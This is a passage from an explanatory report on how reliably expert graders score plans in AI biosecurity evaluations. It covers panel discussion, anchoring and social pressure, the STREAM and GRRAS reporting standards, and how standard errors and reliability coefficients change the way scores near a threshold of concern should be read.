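| Agreement between panels | 0.23 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

For example, three of the panels discussed the same application. Before the meetings, their assigned reviewers had given it average scores of 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3. The panels' final scores were 2.0, 2.9 and 5.0.

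The fall in agreement between panels looks larger in the table than it was, because the first column covers all the applications and the others cover only those that panels discussed. For the discussed applications alone, alpha between panels was already about −0.01 before discussion and stayed close to zero afterward. However, for the 12 applications that more than one panel discussed, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points (p = 0.051). Discussion therefore does not appear to have brought the panels closer together, and it may have pushed them further apart.

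Some of the agreement within panels came from the rules of the meeting. NIH expects the other panel members to score within the range the assigned reviewers have announced, or to tell the panel that they are scoring outside it. *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019) describes these members' scores as anchored to the publicly announced ones.

A Finnish experiment had a similar result. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels, which both reviewed the same 65 health research applications. According to Pier and colleagues, discussion did not improve on the reliability of the independent reviews. That reliability was low to begin with, at about 0.23 according to *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*

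Hofer and colleagues (2000) had doctors review the quality of patients' care and then discuss their ratings in pairs. Discussion increased agreement within each pair but not between pairs, according to *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020).

Discussion changes scores little when independent graders already agree. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* examined a European grant scheme in which about three experts score each proposal and then hold a consensus meeting. The experts' independent scores were already close to one another and to the final score. A biosecurity evaluator who finds similar agreement in a pilot could save most of the cost of meetings.

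The conversations that Pier and colleagues recorded suggest why different panels' scores may diverge. NIH doesn't define exactly how the words on its scale, such as "outstanding" and "exceptional", differ, so each panel works out its own meaning. Members challenged a colleague's score 15 times across the four meetings. In one case, all three assigned reviewers had announced a 4. The chair remarked that they had raised serious concerns and that 4 was a very good score, and all three changed to a 5. They agreed perfectly both before and after, so only the level of their scores changed, and with another chair they might have kept the 4s.

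Panels with more of these challenges also had more score changes, with a correlation of 0.98. That figure comes from only eight data points, so it can't show that the challenges caused the changes.

All this evidence comes from grant applications and medical records, and biosecurity plans may be different. The question of whether a plan includes a necessary step has a right answer, and two separate panels could both find it. They are less likely to agree on how much a "modest" flaw should lower the score.

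### Seniority, first speakers and social pressure

A panel's scores can move towards the senior member's view even if nobody defers, though a junior grader may also defer to a famous colleague. In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recruited 277 medical school faculty to review 47 research proposals online. After scoring a proposal, most reviewers saw scores that supposedly came from other, anonymous reviewers, but the researchers had made these scores up and set them higher or lower at random.

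Reviewers who saw other scores changed their own 47% of the time, according to Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from 'peers'*. Reviewers in a control group, who saw no other scores, never changed theirs. Very highly cited reviewers changed their scores 24% less often than others, and women changed theirs 13% more often than men.

Suppose a senior expert scores a plan 8 and two colleagues each score it 5, for an average of 6. If the colleagues move halfway towards the 8 and the senior expert doesn't move, the average rises to 7. Hiding everyone's names would prevent deference, but it wouldn't prevent this shift, which happens because some people are less willing to change their minds. They may be right to hold firm, but the experiment can't show whether they were, because the invented scores contained no information about the proposals.

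The first person to speak could also have too much influence. Stelmakh and colleagues describe older laboratory studies in which the first solution proposed predicted a group's decision better than the members' initial opinions did. But the first speakers had often chosen to go first, so they may simply have been the most persuasive people in the group.

To separate the two, Stelmakh and colleagues ran a randomised trial on 1,544 papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference. They asked the most positive reviewer to open the online discussion of about half the papers and the most negative reviewer to open the rest. Reviewers complied often enough that those who spoke first had given average scores of 4.03 in the positive group and 2.76 in the negative group, on a scale from 1 to 6.

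The conference accepted 21% of the papers in the positive group and 25% in the negative group. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and a first-speaker effect would have produced a difference in the opposite direction. In both groups, reviewers moved towards the average of their initial scores, and the average score barely changed.

This is reassuring for Delphi panels, whose members also commit to a score before they talk, but less so for RAND's meeting, where experts spoke face to face and the lowest scorer always began. A future panel could easily test whether that speaking order lowered the scores by starting with the lowest scorer for a random half of the plans and the highest scorer for the rest. If scores fell equally in both halves, the speaking order wouldn't be the reason.

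Experts who work together may also find it awkward to contradict each other or to criticise a plan from their own workplace. Two of RAND's eight experts worked at RAND and two at Gryphon Scientific, and the same two organisations supplied the members of the teams. *A Bayesian Approach to Reduce Bias*, by Heyard, Ott and colleagues, describes a Swiss National Science Foundation call that deals with two of these pressures. Panel members with a conflict of interest stay out of the discussion, and everyone else then rates each proposal electronically.

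### Keeping minority scores

Adjudication can easily override a lone dissenter, and in biosecurity it matters whether that person's score was higher or lower than the others. Reviewers in Teplitskiy and colleagues' experiment lowered their very good scores 64% of the time after seeing worse ones, but raised their very bad scores only 24% of the time after seeing better ones. The researchers worry that this puts risky but promising research at a disadvantage. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* raises the related concern that requiring reviewers to reach consensus may discourage applicants from proposing innovative ideas.

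When graders score dangerous plans, a high score is a warning. If discussion lowers high scores more easily than it raises low ones, it will tend to make AI models look safer. It could also hide a warning from the only expert who saw how an unusual plan could succeed.

An evaluator should report the highest original score alongside the final one. If one expert rates a plan much more dangerous than the others do, another specialist can examine the step they disagree about. This takes far less work than having someone new score every plan.

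Graders should be free to change their scores, as long as they write down why. If the reason is that they missed the second page of an answer, the new score is almost certainly better. But a grader who gives no new reason may have changed the score only because they were outnumbered.

### Measure reliability before the discussion

Evaluators should calculate reliability from the scores that graders gave before any discussion. Scores given after a discussion are no longer independent, so a high coefficient may reflect only the discussion itself.

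Suppose three experts score a set of plans, and a single expert's scores have an ICC of 0.5. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of the three has a reliability of 0.75. The experts then discuss the plans and move towards the average for each one, as the conference reviewers did, and the ICC rises to 0.9. The average score for each plan has not changed, so its reliability is still 0.75, although the formula would now give 0.96.

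The final scores may still be better for making a decision, particularly if the discussion exposed oversights. To find out how reliable they are, the evaluator needs at least two panels that discuss the same plans separately. RAND could have done this for a few of the plans by splitting its eight experts into two groups, each with two biology and two security experts. If the two groups' scores had been closer to each other after discussion than before, that would have been evidence that discussion made the scores more reliable.

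## Reporting agreement and reading scores that come without it

An evaluator can report how closely graders agreed in a few sentences. An invented report on an uplift study might say:

"We drew 40 of the 160 plans at random. Three microbiologists with doctorates, none of whom works for the developer, independently scored all 40. They did not know who had used the AI model. Before any discussion, the single-grader ICC for absolute agreement was 0.62 for total scores (95% interval 0.47 to 0.77) and 0.41 for feasibility."

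This shows that a single expert's total score is moderately reliable, but a single expert's feasibility score is a weak basis for a decision. It contains no information that would help anyone build a weapon.

### What to disclose

| Item | What to state | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Graders | Number, qualifications, recruitment and training | Public, without names |
| Overlap | How many answers had two or more independent scores, and how the evaluator chose them | Public |
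| Blinding | Whether graders knew the model, the group or one another's scores | Public |
| Coefficient | Its name and exact form, with a 95% interval | Public |
| Spread | Average, standard deviation and standard error of the scores | Public |
| Criteria | Agreement on each criterion separately | Usually public |
| Adjudication | The rule for settling conflicts, and scores before and after | Public as summaries |
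| Independence | Who chose and paid the graders, and who could change a score | Public |
| Rubric | What each criterion covers, in general terms | Full text restricted |
| Answers and graders' reasons | Harmless or redacted examples | Full text restricted |

The exact form of the coefficient matters because "agreement of 0.85" could be a percentage, a kappa or an ICC. If it is the ICC for the average of five graders' scores, the ICC for one grader is only about 0.53.

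Reports should also explain what the interval covers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has an interval from 74% to 89%. That interval reflects how much the score could change with a different set of similar questions, but not how much it could change with a different grader.

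The rules SecureBio has published for its own assessments are a good model for independence. It discloses whether the developer paid, refuses funding that depends on the results, and keeps control of the analysis. Developers can ask it to redact confidential business information, but not to hide unfavourable findings. A report on expert grading should include the same information about the graders, since an independent evaluator can still use graders who regularly consult for the developer.

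### What the STREAM standard asks

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models in August 2025, after consulting 23 outside experts. It has 28 criteria, and a report can earn full, half or no credit for each. Three of them apply when people grade the answers:

| Criterion | Half credit | Full credit also requires |
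|---|---|---|
| Who graded | Qualifications and affiliations | Number of graders and how the evaluator recruited them |
| How they graded | Content of the instructions and rubric, and whether grading was blind | Number of independent graders per item and how they settled disagreements |
| How far they agreed | Whether there was "high agreement among graders" | "An appropriate summary statistic", such as kappa or Krippendorff's alpha |

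If a test has too few questions for an agreement statistic, the report can say so and describe the raters' disagreements in words. It should also point out any disagreement that could change the assessment of the model.

These are useful minimum requirements, but a report could meet them and still mislead. It can earn half credit for agreement by calling agreement high without giving a number, and full credit by giving a Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings and so ignores differences in how strict the raters are. The criterion for agreement doesn't require an interval, separate figures for each criterion, or scores from before the discussion.

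One of the standard's own model passages gives an invented example in which graders discuss the answers they scored differently and drop those they can't agree on, 7% of the total. This makes the remaining scores look more reliable and could remove the most unusual answers, so a report should give the results with and without the dropped answers.

STREAM covers tests with fixed questions, but not uplift studies or red teaming, where experts score many of the longest plans. For those, an evaluator can use guidelines from medicine, the 2011 Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS). They include a 15-item checklist, according to *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)*. The checklist, reprinted in *Handheld Dynamometer for Hamstring Strength Test Using Two Different Hand Placements/Methods*, covers the raters' training,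 whether they worked independently, how the researchers chose the sample size, and statistical uncertainty.

GRRAS also separates reliability from agreement, which people often confuse. Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026), in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, define reliability as the ability to tell subjects apart and agreement as how nearly identical the scores are. A report needs a figure for each, such as an ICC for reliability and a standard error in points for agreement. Pittelkow and colleagues are reviewing the research since 2015 to prepare an updated guideline.

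### How developers' reports compare

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, which was still at version 1 in October 2025. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the results show what the developers chose to report, not whether they followed the standard.

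Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and 8 were met fully. Descriptions of individual tests met fewer. OpenAI's description of its long-form biorisk questions met 8 of 22 applicable criteria at least partly, and its description of its open-ended questions about laboratory protocols met 11 of 20. No report included an example question or specified what result would have changed its conclusion. These totals combine all the criteria, so they don't show how well developers reported grader agreement.

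Reed and colleagues also had to make judgements. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately, then all three discussed the differences and occasionally voted. In describing this process, they don't report how often the first two scores differed, although under STREAM developers should publish that kind of figure. They probably weren't trying to hide it, and the same may be true of some developers who leave such figures out.

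### Keeping the hazardous part private

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out what the forum's member AI developers think they should share. The public tier includes the general method, participants' expertise, the method of analysis, the main findings and the study's limitations. Full threat models and detailed methods go only to trusted networks, such as government agencies and vetted researchers. Information about a model's specific weaknesses goes only to the few parties who need to know, at least until the developer has fixed them.

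Grader agreement isn't on the forum's list, but it fits in the public tier as part of the method of analysis. However, if a test has one criterion for each stage of making a weapon, the scores for each criterion could reveal where a model would help an attacker most. In that case, the evaluator could publish the agreement figures under neutral labels and restrict the scores.

STREAM lets a developer share sensitive details privately with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and publish that party's statement about them. For expert grading, the independent party could recalculate the ICC from the restricted scores and confirm the published figure. SecureBio helps readers who can't see redacted material by stating whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

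The Frontier Model Forum reports an argument for more openness about testing when a developer claims that a model can't do something dangerous, because if the claim is true, the details of the test are less likely to help an attacker. Reviewers of such a claim also have the most need to know whether a strict grader produced the low scores.

### Turning reliability into points

A coefficient doesn't show directly how far one answer's score might be wrong. The standard error of measurement expresses this in points. It is the square root of the unwanted variance:

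standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

If scores out of 10 have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 2 × √0.5 = 1.4 points with a reliability of 0.5, and 2 × √0.15 = 0.8 points with a reliability of 0.85. The reliability has to match how the scores are used, so comparing one grader's score with a fixed threshold calls for the single-grader, absolute-agreement ICC.

An answer's true score is the average it would get from a very large number of qualified graders. (They could all be wrong, so a true score isn't necessarily an accurate one.) If the threshold of concern is 8 and errors follow a bell curve, these are the chances that one grader puts an answer at or above it:

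| True score | Reliability 0.5 | Reliability 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8% | 0.5% |
| 7 | 24% | 10% |
| 8 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 76% | 90% |

At the lower reliability, one grader would miss about a quarter of the answers that deserve a 9.

Even when scores are highly reliable, many pass/fail decisions near the threshold are still wrong. Tighe, McManus and colleagues (2010), in *The standard error of measurement is a more appropriate measure of quality*, simulated 10,000 candidates taking the same exam twice, with a reliability of 0.9. Of the 1,565 who passed the first time, 458 (29%) failed the second, although nothing about them had changed.

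### What a score of 8 means

Readers usually know an answer's score but not its true score. With a standard error of 1.4, the band from 6.6 to 9.4 describes the scores that an answer with a true score of 8 would tend to get, so it doesn't show that an answer scored 8 probably has a true score in that range. *The Comedy of Measurement Errors* warns that misinterpretations of this kind are widespread, even in authoritative sources.

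The difference matters because high scores are partly luck. If most answers deserve about 5, an 8 is more likely to be a good answer that got a generous score than an excellent one that got a harsh score. The best estimate therefore lies closer to the average:

estimated true score = average + reliability × (score − average)

Tighe and colleagues distinguish the standard error of measurement from the standard error of estimation, which applies to this estimate and equals the standard deviation × √(reliability × (1 − reliability)). If the average score is 5, an answer scored 8 looks like this:

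| | Reliability 0.5 | Reliability 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated true score | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| Standard error of estimation | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Chance that the true score is at least 8 | 7% | 26% |

The score of 8 raised the chance that the answer belongs above the threshold from under 2% to 7%, or about fourfold. It therefore makes sense to have other experts score the answer independently rather than ignore it.

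*Psychometrics for physicians* (Tavakol and O'Brien, 2022) explains that exam boards sometimes lower a pass mark by one or more standard errors to give candidates the benefit of the doubt. For dangerous plans, a lower threshold is the cautious choice. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* supports caution, arguing that in biorisk a false negative is far worse than a false positive.

At a reliability of 0.5, lowering the threshold from 8 to 6.6 would catch 84% of the answers with a true score of exactly 8, instead of 50%. But it would raise the share of all answers over the threshold from 7% to 21%. An evaluator could use the lower threshold to decide which answers need more graders and keep 8 as the threshold for the final average.

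Like limits of agreement, the standard error hardly depends on how varied the answers are. When Tighe and colleagues looked only at the simulated candidates who had passed, reliability fell from 0.90 to 0.70, but the standard error rose only from 3.1 to 3.2 percentage points. In the real medical exams they studied, the second-stage exam had lower average reliability than the first (0.80 against 0.91) but a slightly smaller standard error.

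Tavakol and O'Brien warn that the standard error of measurement doesn't work well at the ends of a scale. The most dangerous plans are at one end, so an evaluator should check the error among answers near the threshold. The evaluator can do this without a reliability coefficient by dividing the standard deviation of the differences between two graders' scores by √2. For the earlier example of ten plans scored out of 100, that gives 6.4 / 1.41 = 4.5 points, not counting the 5-point gap in strictness between the graders.

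### Reading a report with no coefficient

Many reports on expert grading include no measure of agreement between graders. A reader can still ask whether grader error could have created, hidden or reversed the result, and then check whether the conclusion holds under both a low and a high assumed reliability.

Reasonable reliability values for one grader are 0.35, about the average in journal peer review, and 0.85, the figure for harm scores in *FUSE*. The 0.85 may be too high for a batch of similar plans. If the report doesn't give a standard deviation and there are 30 or 40 scores, a quarter of the difference between the highest and lowest is a rough substitute.

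Suppose a report describes an uplift study with 40 people in each group. One expert scored all the plans out of 10. The AI group averaged 5.0 and the internet group 4.4, each with a standard deviation of 2. The report states that the difference wasn't statistically significant and concludes that the model gives no material help, which it defines as a gain of one standard deviation in the true quality of plans.

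Grader error makes the difference look smaller in standard deviations, so the reader divides the result by the square root of the assumed reliability:

| | As reported | Reliability 0.35 | Reliability 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 95% interval | −0.14 to 0.74 | −0.24 to 1.25 | −0.15 to 0.80 |

If the expert was highly reliable, the study rules out a material gain. If the expert was no more reliable than a typical peer reviewer, it doesn't. The missing coefficient could therefore change the conclusion, and the reader should treat the question as open. (If the report had defined material help as a number of points, this correction wouldn't be necessary, because the interval in points already includes random grader error.)

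The same report might add that 3 of the 40 AI-assisted plans scored at least 8. To test a count like this, the reader also has to consider strictness. The strict expert in FUSE scored about 10 points out of 100 below the others, so one point out of 10 is a plausible gap. If true scores follow a bell curve, the expected number of plans that deserve at least an 8 is:

| | Reliability 0.35 | Reliability 0.85 |
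|---|---|---|
| Expert of average strictness | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Expert one point too strict | 1.8 | 5.6 |

The real number could easily be anywhere from zero to six. Random error tends to inflate the count, because more middling plans get a lucky 8 than excellent plans get an unlucky 7. Strict scoring tends to lower it. The table can't account for a single brilliant plan that doesn't fit the curve, so someone should still read the three high-scoring plans.

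If different experts scored the two groups, differences in strictness could reverse the result. For example, if the expert scoring the AI plans was one point more lenient than the expert scoring the rest, the reported gain of 0.6 would really be a loss of 0.4.

Sometimes a conclusion holds even when the paper reports no agreement coefficient. If all the plans scored 3 or less and the threshold was 8, a typical plan would still fall below the threshold after correcting for an expert who was two points too strict. Leaving out the coefficient would then be poor reporting, but not a reason to reject the result.

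### Why reports are brief, and whether that is justified

Developers have three main reasons for saying little: hazardous content, speed and cost.

The Frontier Model Forum warns of information hazards and of attention hazards, in which a report harms security by drawing attention to a dangerous possibility. These risks justify withholding answers and detailed rubrics, but not the number of graders or an ICC.

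Ho and Berg argue that hazards are unlikely to be the full explanation, because system cards also omit harmless details. They cite Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, in which the internet group scored 25% and one threshold for concern was five times that, or 125%. The system card didn't give the range of possible scores, so readers couldn't tell whether anyone could reach the threshold. They add that developers may have an incentive to test or report too little, because worrying results lead to extra safety work.

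Evaluators can have little time to test a model before its release. SecureBio had access to two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for only one week in April 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), its team received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished its report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published its own summary on 2 December. A panel might not have time to score every plan twice on that schedule, but an evaluator can add agreement figures after the release.

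Cost justifies having few graders better than it justifies not reporting how many there were or how well they agreed. An evaluator who already has overlapping scores can calculate a coefficient in minutes, and McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough to meet many of STREAM's criteria. Without overlapping scores, a second expert has to grade some of the same answers. At the $100 per grading assumed earlier, grading 30 plans would cost $3,000. That is little compared with the cost of an uplift study, though finding an available vetted expert may be harder than paying one.

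Some recent criticism concerns interpretation more than secrecy. In a November essay, *What Did We Actually Measure?*, the biochemist Batalis (2026) treats AI safety evaluations as experiments and asks what each one measured and which claims that measurement supports. For instance, a model that can spot errors planted in a published protocol may not be able to help someone whose experiment has failed. Batalis says explicitly that this isn't a criticism of the evaluations themselves.

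Batalis doesn't discuss grader agreement, but the same questions apply to it. A single expert's score of 8 reflects one person's opinion of a plan on one reading. An evaluator needs more experts to claim that experts consider the plan dangerous, and evidence from outside the panel to claim that the plan would work.

Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, announced a review in September of how far biosecurity evaluations are from estimates of real-world risk. Turner's one-line summary praises the people and organisations doing the work, so citing the review as an accusation of bad faith would be wrong. But the gap it describes limits what better reporting can achieve, because a developer could publish every item on the checklist and still have measured something only loosely related to the danger.

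Brief reports also make it hard for evaluators to learn from one another. NTI (2026), a security organisation that helps convene a working group of evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, says many of them have developed their methods with little technical exchange. If two countries' panels gave similar models average scores of 4 and 6, nobody could tell whether the models or the graders differed unless both panels had also scored some of the same plans. These shared plans could be harmless, so neither country would have to reveal its sensitive questions.
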